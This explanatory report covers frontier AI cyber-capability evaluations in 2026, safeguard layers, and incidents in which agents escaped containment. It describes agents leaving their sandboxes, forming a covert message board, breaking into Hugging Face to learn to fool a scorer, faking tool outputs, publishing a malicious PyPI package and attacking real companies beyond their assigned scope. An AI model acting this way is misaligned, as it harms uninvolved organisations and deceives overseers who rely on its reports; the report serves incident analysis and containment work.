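# Reckless behaviour and weak safeguards in frontier AI models, and the release of cyber-capable systems

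## Cyber-capable models, their tests and their safeguards

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. By 2026, several had become cyber-capable, meaning they could find and exploit software weaknesses over many steps with little human help, given a target and ordinary tools. This skill is as useful to defenders who want to fix flaws as to intruders who want to exploit them, and both companies and governments run tests to measure it.

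Some of those tests went wrong in the summer of 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models made by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had got into real systems during testing, usually by simple methods such as reusing exposed credentials. The incidents made it more urgent for developers to decide how far anyone can rely on the restraint that training puts into a model, and whether to release a model with these skills to the public, and on what terms.

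### How an agent works through a security task

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an AI agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a command line, a memory or a web browser, and give it a goal to pursue with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls those tools and the code that connects them to the model *scaffolding*.

In a typical security test, the tester writes a prompt that describes a scenario, names a target machine and states what the agent must retrieve from it. The model writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then issues a command. The scaffolding runs the command and returns the output to the model, and the cycle repeats without human input. According to Anthropic, the runs in which its Claude models broke into outside systems each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

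Testers cap the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that a run may use, and this cap affects the result a good deal. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) drew on security tests with caps of 50 million tokens for a short exercise and 100 million for a long one. The agent made five attempts at each task and received only pass-or-fail feedback. Newer models gained the most from large budgets, so a test with a small budget can miss much of the progress between generations, and a low score may mean only that the model ran out of tokens.

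### CTF tasks and cyber ranges

The short exercises are capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), a format borrowed from human hacking competitions. The agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, from a target system, which makes success easy to score. Each task tests one or two skills in isolation. A cyber range is a simulated computer network, built by experts, on which the agent must combine many such steps, moving from machine to machine towards a final objective.

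The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, has tracked their cyber capabilities since 2023. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and no model solved an expert-level capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge before April 2025. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

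This result is limited evidence about real attacks, because on this range the agent started with network access and faced no active defenders or penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once inside, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the result shows little about its ability to attack the industrial systems.

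By May, about a month after that failure, AISI had received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. These figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also estimates the rate of progress. It measures the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes in 80% of attempts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months; by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both beat the trend by a wide margin.

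The exact rate is somewhat uncertain because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI timed few humans on those. But the estimate does not obviously overstate the models' abilities. AISI limited them to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep comparisons over time fair, yet Mythos Preview still solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the set was too easy to measure the limits of its ability.

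AISI responded by building harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, reports results from the hardest so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, has no weak path deliberately built in for the agent to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about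 $50.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes two caveats to the simulated-network results: no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Further evidence comes from the testing firm Irregular, which sets models against current off-the-shelf software and hardware, also with no planted flaw. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on the easiest tier of these challenges rises from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

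OpenAI places GPT-5.6 Sol at its High threshold and both Astra models at the next one, Critical. It rates a model Critical if it judges that the model can, without human guidance, either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a stated goal. AISI considers that its Zero Energy results support the Astra models' rating.

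Any of these companies could build a model that can hack without intending to. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI regards attack skills as increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. Ability in a test also doesn't translate directly into harm. Martin wrote that by late September 2026 software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

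### Why testers take the safeguards off

Nearly all of these results come from models running without some of the protections in the public versions. Testers turn filters off because they would otherwise measure the filter as much as the model and learn little about what an attacker could do after getting round it. AISI, as a trusted partner of the developers, can have the filters disabled to see the most a model can do, and Anthropic describes this arrangement as standard for security evaluations.

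Internet access has a similar rationale. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in July 2026 in which agents acted against real people and organisations. The institute says it gave the agents internet access deliberately, because a capable human attacker would have it and the agents needed it to download tools. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. In Anthropic's case, by contrast, the prompts told the model it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

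### Layers of protection

Several safeguards may keep a cyber-capable model from harming a victim. The innermost is the model's trained disposition, meaning what it tends to do when nothing external prevents it, such as whether it checks that a target is legitimate or stops when it could continue only by hurting someone. OpenAI regards this alignment as its main safeguard and adds monitoring for misaligned behaviour. Refusal training is narrower. It teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and it works only when the model recognises a request as harmful.

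Other safeguards sit outside the model. A cyber classifier is a filter that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those related to hacking. Account checks vary the rules by user. OpenAI, for instance, has its models refuse a broader range of security requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk, and broadens its monitoring of them. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from reaching anything outside it. Live monitoring follows an agent's actions as they happen and may stop the agent. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended monitoring inside the company to every full run, including chains of thought.

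Most of these safeguards were missing when the tests went wrong. In AISI's tests, the classifiers were off and the agents had internet access. The institute's general security monitoring detected suspicious traffic after the fact, but it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Its sandbox served its narrower purpose, in that no agent tried to break out into AISI's own systems. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers were also off, and isolation from the internet existed only in the prompt. Account checks don't stop authorised testers, and refusal training does little when hacking is the assigned task.

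The only remaining safeguard was the model's disposition to stay within its task, and the testers had not clearly defined the task's limits. Anthropic's prompts did not list which systems were in scope. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone because it assumed that models with alignment training would not need the instruction. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked, which is very likely true. It also accepts that a model should behave properly when other safeguards fail, and these tests came unusually close to testing the model's disposition alone.

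AISI paused its riskiest security evaluations after the July incident and had resumed most of its evaluation work by 1 October. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which AISI published that day, describes the changes: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how AISI designs the tests.

### Misuse and misalignment

A cyber-capable model can do harm through misuse or misalignment. In misuse, a person directs the harm, as when a criminal has the model break into a computer system. Misalignment occurs when the model goes beyond its assigned task, which the user may not want. AISI calls such steps *unsanctioned actions*.

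Security tests make it harder to tell requested actions from unsanctioned ones, because the tester does ask for an attack. But the request covers only a mock target. An agent that uses the same methods on a real company has taken an unsanctioned action, even if its commands are identical to those a criminal might have ordered.

The distinction between misuse and misalignment matters for choosing protections. Refusals and account checks guard mainly against misuse, since they screen requests and the people making them. A sandbox limits harm from either source. A classifier that reads the model's outputs can too, because it responds to what the model is doing, regardless of who wanted it done. The 2026 incidents fall under misalignment, and AISI concluded from its own that capable agents can cause harm in internal research or privileged-access settings.

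### Release options and the models involved

A developer with a finished model has roughly four choices. It can keep the model for internal use. It can make a restricted release to selected organisations or verified users. It can offer the model to everyone through its own servers, with classifiers and monitoring attached. Or it can publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer can later tighten or withdraw access under the first three options, but once it publishes the weights, users can strip out the safeguards and nobody can recall the model.

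Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI put a comparable model, GPT-5.5, on general release, as Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes. Claude Mythos 5 followed in June. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes it as a modest improvement on security benchmarks. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three of AISI's newer ranges, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model finished AISI's hardest range. In July, AISI had estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

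| Model | Maker | Date | Release status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | General |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 | Restricted |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Spring 2026 | General, with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | By July 2026 | General |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | Released; AISI tested a configuration not on sale |
| Unnamed research model, about as capable as Mythos 5 | Anthropic | By July 2026 | Internal only |
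| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | By July 2026 | General, with safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2026 | General, with cyber classifiers |
| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | After Mythos 5, 2026 | In production use |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Second half of 2026 | General, with safeguards |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | General, with safeguards |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | October 2026 | Open weights since November |

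## OpenAI's models and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for developers. They did it to cheat on the test. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators have each published an account of the incident.

### The test and the models

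The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark built by outside researchers who had no part in OpenAI's run. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a specified vulnerability, and the agent must write a working exploit for it and retrieve a flag as proof. Agents were told to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigated the incident for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

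Many of the tasks were impossible because the software contained the flaw but nobody could turn it into a working attack. The benchmark's creators estimated that roughly 30–40% of the tasks were like this, and OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898.

OpenAI ran the test with its cyber classifiers off, the models' refusals reduced, and none of the system prompts or automatic review used in its public products. The agents had no direct internet connection. They installed software through a shared package server running JFrog's Artifactory, which fetched packages from outside for them. This server was one of the few things that agents in separate sandboxes could all reach.

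The attack involved two models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar scale that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI (2026) called the research model "pre-release" when it disclosed the incident, but clarified a week later that the model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

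### Warnings from May to early July

OpenAI's August technical report dates the first clear signs of trouble to May. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on web links it could not open. After reasoning at length, it tried to break into the package server to get online. The attempt failed, but it left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file deliberately left a note there asking any agent that had it to upload it. Others found such notes the next day and began writing their own, and the server became a message board. The agents did not need to hack the server to post there, because OpenAI had given them a shared login.

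By 26 May, some of OpenAI's agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. That day, other agents, which had some approved web access, found six exposed Hugging Face access tokens belonging to other people and used them to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. This was six weeks before the break-in, and OpenAI has no evidence that the two were connected. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

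On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights on the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

It ran for another week, until the agents' heavy use knocked out the server late on 4 July. This time the responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control. The responders took the server offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable routes and reported the flaw to JFrog. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

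OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. The responders treated the outage as an ordinary security fault and found and closed the hole, which did not change the agents' tendency to look for holes. OpenAI has since added a procedure for escalating misaligned behaviour to its incident plan, which suggests that staff had no clear way to raise that kind of concern. It also concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response.

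Rebuilding the server also could not undo the research model's training, part of which took place while the message board and the route to the internet were open.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July. That evening, an agent with an impossible task started a new message board on the rebuilt server, using a method that the repairs had not blocked. Over 50 agents joined in the first few hours, and one wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched on ExploitGym had used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

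Accounts of the attack's length differ, mainly because they count from different starting points. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's longer period includes an earlier stage, in which the agents took over a sandbox that someone had rented from the cloud company Modal and used it as their base. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's account, reported that most of the 17,600 actions failed.

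On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a weakness in the system that processes uploaded datasets and used it to get private data from Hugging Face's servers. After a second agent reproduced the result, hundreds of agents left other projects to join in.

By that afternoon they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to having administrator access to several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 production workers, collected credentials for other internal services and downloaded four private code repositories.

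The damage to users was small by comparison. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appear to relate to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, CyberGym. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. Both findings fit an attack with a narrow aim, but Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a pattern across several alerts revealed the intrusion. By 13 July, Hugging Face had cut the agents off. Three days later it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed the whole attack to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. The company also informed law enforcement. It had used an open-weight model for its forensic analysis after commercial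 models blocked the work, a problem discussed in a later section.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. Willison (2026) dates this contact to 16 July in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network, where ExploitGym agents were attacking the company's research infrastructure. Some of them ran on a third model, also unreleased and from the same family as the later Astra. They had found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. From there they took control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud. At 17:34 UTC, one agent captured a flag by solving its challenge in the intended way. Responders began shutting the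 test down three minutes later.

The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They called Hugging Face to warn it, and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

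### What the agents were after

Both companies first concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. The outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, disagreed after six days at OpenAI's offices. They had the messages from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought.

According to Greenblatt's own summary of the investigation (2026), the agents worked out within four hours how ExploitGym generates its flags. They could then produce the correct flag for any task, so they had little need for the answers. But they had also read the paper describing the benchmark, and they inferred from it that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. They hoped that material on Hugging Face would help them learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI had never implemented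 such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without the break-in by submitting the flags they had generated.

The agents worked together to a degree that surprised people who study these systems. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Other agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, because the results would help the rest. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

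The agents' chains of thought are the most troubling evidence in the case. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because the research seemed useful and they were inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

Some agents also faked tool outputs, which appear in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. All the fakes that investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning was nearly always about deceiving the automated scorer. Attempts to deceive people were rare. In a representative example of the worst attempts, an agent submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face with a misleading description. These findings are somewhat reassuring about the agents' intentions but less so about oversight, because a falsified transcript would mislead anyone who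 relied on it, even if the agent meant to deceive only the scorer.

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information. The investigators report that they disclosed any redaction important to their conclusions. A more serious weakness is that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, to analyse the transcripts, which were too long for three people to read. The model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The figures for the size of the message board and the number of transcripts are therefore more reliable than the account of motives, which depends on the passages the model selected.

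### OpenAI's explanation and its changes

OpenAI attributes the behaviour largely to reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend. It reviewed old training runs and found that agents had earned rewards for this. One agent, asked to recreate a software library that it could test but not see, found a way to reach the hidden original and copied it. The copy earned a reward, so training reinforced the method. During one run that contributed to the research model, agents probed infrastructure outside their task more often, and the more serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents also became more frequent.

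The test gave agents many opportunities to act on these habits. The tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI's retrospective explanation is plausible and fits these figures, but OpenAI has not retrained the model without the faulty rewards to see whether the behaviour disappears.

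In August, OpenAI announced changes to containment, monitoring and training. It is restricting outbound network access across its research systems and requires high-risk code to run in more strongly isolated sandboxes. It is extending automated monitoring of chains of thought to training and evaluation runs of its frontier models. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It is also running alignment tests on models it uses only internally, which would have included the research model.

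The 27 June alert is a reason to be somewhat cautious about that claim. OpenAI had a warning then, and its responders roughly understood what the agents were doing, but the test continued. The rule that staff must pause when in doubt may therefore matter more than the extra monitoring.

The break-in was one of several containment failures at OpenAI. On 20 July, the day before it disclosed the attack, the company reported that a pre-release model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In September, a research model gained limited internet access, weeks after OpenAI set out a plan to close off routes to the internet.

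OpenAI has paused training twice in response to such problems. The August pause covered some of its reinforcement learning, and the pause after the September incident covered its most capable models. It has since built a central system for halting jobs. It has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough for a given use. It reviews each model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release.

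### Containment failure or misbehaving model

Many security practitioners see the break-in mainly as a containment failure. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lasting lessons are the old ones of isolating whatever executes code and limiting what each credential can do. The attacker used familiar techniques, though with new speed and autonomy. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* adds that the attack did not require a leap beyond the known capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5. On this view, the responsibility lies with OpenAI, which contained a capable attacker poorly and turned off the alarms. Schneier asked why OpenAI was not facing charges under US computer-crime law, and compared the case to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped from a laboratory.

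OpenAI's later tests give this reading some support. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the system prompt and surrounding software from its coding product, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Its automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, and a hundredfold reduction may not be enough at this scale. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents in the attack, about seven would have remained, and a single agent found both the credentials and the first weakness in Hugging Face's systems.

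The other reading is that the model should not have broken into Hugging Face, however weak its containment was. Turning off refusals explains why an agent would attack the target it was given, but not why it would attack a company that nobody had mentioned. The instructions also restricted each agent to one vulnerability, and the agents put great effort into getting round that limit. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned but describes the circumstances as rare. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

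The two readings of what went wrong are compatible, but they matter in different settings. Better containment would probably have stopped this attack, and it is the quicker fix. But it offers little protection once a company gives agents internet access and real credentials to do useful work. Safety then depends much more on how the model behaves and on whoever is monitoring it.

The incident showed that models could use the skills measured on benchmarks against a real company with working defences, which tests on the simulated networks described earlier could not show. It also showed that agents in separate sandboxes could find one another and organise an attack that no person had asked for.

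The incident is much weaker evidence of how often models behave this way. The 700 agents recruited one another and shared their methods, so they were not independent trials, and a few early choices may have shaped everything that followed. GPT-5.6 Sol's 5% share is also weak evidence of its restraint unless we know how many of its agents had the chance to join. Estimating a rate requires many separate, controlled runs with several models in the same situation. Anthropic's later simulated replica of the attack made this possible.

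## Break-ins by Anthropic, Meta and Google models during tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. By late September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all confirmed that their models had broken into real organisations during tests that the firm Irregular built or ran. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models did not have to break out of a sandbox, because a set-up error had left an internet connection open. Anthropic has described its cases in by far the most detail. Each of its models worked alone, so these cases are better evidence of what a model does without other agents recruiting it than the Hugging Face attack is.

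### The search through Anthropic's records

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) came out a week later and covers 141,006 runs in which a model could have got online. The company took a day to find three incidents, spread over six runs. On 27 July it contacted Irregular and the three affected organisations. It reached two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion, and was still trying to reach the third when it published. The earliest incidents dated from April, so a victim could have gone about three months without knowing.

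Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The total includes every run in which internet access was possible, whether or not the model found the connection or had any reason to look for one, so the figure doesn't measure how often Claude attacks outsiders when it has the chance.

The search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic wanted to publish quickly and had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, but the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found the incident after coming across those runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

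Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026. By then the company had notified everyone affected.

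The wider search is fairly reassuring, but it relies on Claude's judgement of other Claude runs, and finding four known incidents again is a small test for a scan of that size. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes milder cases from a separate check of recent internal tests, in which models used various sandbox misconfigurations. None of these led to a break-in to an outside system.

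### What the four tests had in common

The prompts in all four capture-the-flag tasks told Claude that it was in a simulation and, wrongly, that it had no internet access. They also left the scope undefined. The filters were off, but the models kept their safety training, unlike the "helpful-only" versions that Anthropic sometimes tests. OpenAI, by contrast, had reduced its models' refusals for its run of ExploitGym.

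The open connection resulted from what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew about it until the July review.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the malicious package

Mythos 5 had to hack a fictional company. Early in the run it found credentials inside the exercise that also gave it access to the real internet. It then read a document suggesting that one of the company's users would periodically install a particular Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public repository most Python software is installed from. Mythos 5 decided to publish one containing malicious code and wait for the user's machine to install it.

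This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust and install. Anthropic isn't sure whether the exercise was meant to be solved this way, but considers it plausible. The plan made sense within the fictional scenario, but the repository was the real one.

Mythos 5 spent most of the run getting a PyPI account. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. When it couldn't find a free number, it tried several ways of getting money to buy one, including searching for cryptocurrency. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. The model had settled on its plan within the first 70 of its 1,881 actions and did not publish the package until about action 1,400, so it had more than 1,300 actions in which to reconsider.

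Fifteen outside systems installed the package and ran its code. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials to Mythos 5 during the installation, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour. The model published three versions in all and was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

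The package name probably limited the damage, since ordinary developers had little reason to install something mentioned only in a fictional company's documents. But Mythos 5 had no control over who installed it, and when it published the package it did not know that the vendor existed. Anthropic regards this as the most worrying of its incidents and has published the transcript. Experiments described in a later section address whether the model really took PyPI for part of a simulation.

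### Claude Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name

Opus 4.7's task was to break into a fictional company's chat application and find the name of one of its users. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company, and found a real company with a nearly identical name and a working web application.

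Within about 100 actions of finding the site, the model had downloaded every user's email address, read other user data, deleted an account and copied users' chat histories. It counted 433 users. The attack ended when the site's backend stopped responding.

In four runs of this test, the model attacked the same company. It also found accounts whose names suggested a hacking exercise, and Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had created them. Anthropic says the names clashed because Irregular had chosen one already in use as a website address, which a simple search before the test should have revealed.

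In July Anthropic called this the most serious impact of the three incidents it then knew about. It said the runs had extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, but did not mention the deleted account, which appears only in the September assessment. In all four runs the model recognised that the company was real and carried on, generally assuming that the company was part of the exercise.

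### The research model that stopped

The third incident involved an internal research model that Anthropic expects to be about as capable as Mythos 5. The model was supposed to attack a set of machines through a gateway. The prompt's statement about internet access was again wrong, because the target machines were online and the model could route traffic through them.

For about the first 470 actions, the model worked on the task as intended. Then its target disappeared, because the test environment was set to shut that machine down after 24 hours whether or not the model had finished. The model searched for the missing machine and reached the public internet. After spending a long time testing whether this internet was real, it concluded that it was in a sealed copy and scanned roughly 9,000 targets. It mistook the live machines it found near its old target for ones set up for other competitors.

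The model used basic, well-known techniques to get into one company's application, download files and install a script for controlling the machine remotely. Anthropic first reported in its September assessment that the model had entered several neighbouring systems, but corrected this the next day to say that it had tried several and got into one.

The model stopped more than 450 actions after it began attacking neighbouring systems, when it recognised the name of a real company and declared the system out of scope. This is the only one of Anthropic's four incidents in which the model chose to stop. Anthropic took some encouragement from this in July because the model was the newest of the three it had found in such incidents, but conceded that it should have stopped sooner. That encouragement now looks premature, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic later re-ran the end of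 the transcript.

### The early Opus 4.6 that could not quit

The oldest incident, from January 2026, involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* confirms that Irregular built this test as well. The model accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. The model determined this and issued the command to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's own test software. The model tried to give up seven more times.

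The model first looked for permitted ways to reach the target. When those failed, it explored its surroundings and reached the internet by the same route the research model later used. It came across a third party's machine, found a password in a file there and gained administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to get into, and read personal information about one person. The run ended when the model used up its token budget.

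The attack would very likely not have happened if the command to quit had worked, since the model tried to quit before it looked outside the exercise. This is largely why Anthropic is less concerned about this case than about the others. But even with the command broken, the model could have kept to the exercise until its budget ran out instead of attacking anyone.

The fourth case dates from January, whereas the July report had put the earliest incidents in April. It shows that at least one of the openings to the internet had existed for months before the research model found it. Anthropic continued to run tests during that time, and neither company noticed the opening.

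In two of the four tests, the task had become impossible by the time the model turned to outsiders, and in a third the model had made no progress for about 1,800 actions. OpenAI's agents had also converged on tasks that no model could solve. A model seems to be particularly dangerous when it has run out of legitimate options but still has a large budget, and Anthropic's new rules for testers take this into account.

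### Anthropic's changes of 31 August

Anthropic conceded in August that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had been tightening its security since April, when it redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features. Anthropic said this effort had missed evaluations, especially outside ones. The company monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it ran an automated review of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

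After the incidents, it paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which it trains models by trial and error) for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained paused pending manual review or a better monitor.

The main addition is a classifier that monitors tests as they run for models aggressively probing their sandbox, trying to escape it or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When the classifier detects this behaviour, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic later tried its new blocking monitors on the incidents and reports that they reliably catch such behaviour. A version for training differs slightly, because Anthropic did not want to reward models for learning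 to evade it.

Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests into more strongly isolated sandboxes, and now has unreleased models attack them to find weaknesses first. It extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Since September, its pre-release testing has included a faulty capture-the-flag task that a model cannot solve without leaving the permitted scope.

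Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now meet several conditions:

- The test runs in a hardened sandbox that, by default, can connect only to the model itself. The tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the first run, the tester has the model try to break out, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- The tester confirms that the task is solvable in principle.
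- The prompt states which targets, actions and networks are in scope. It phrases limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment.
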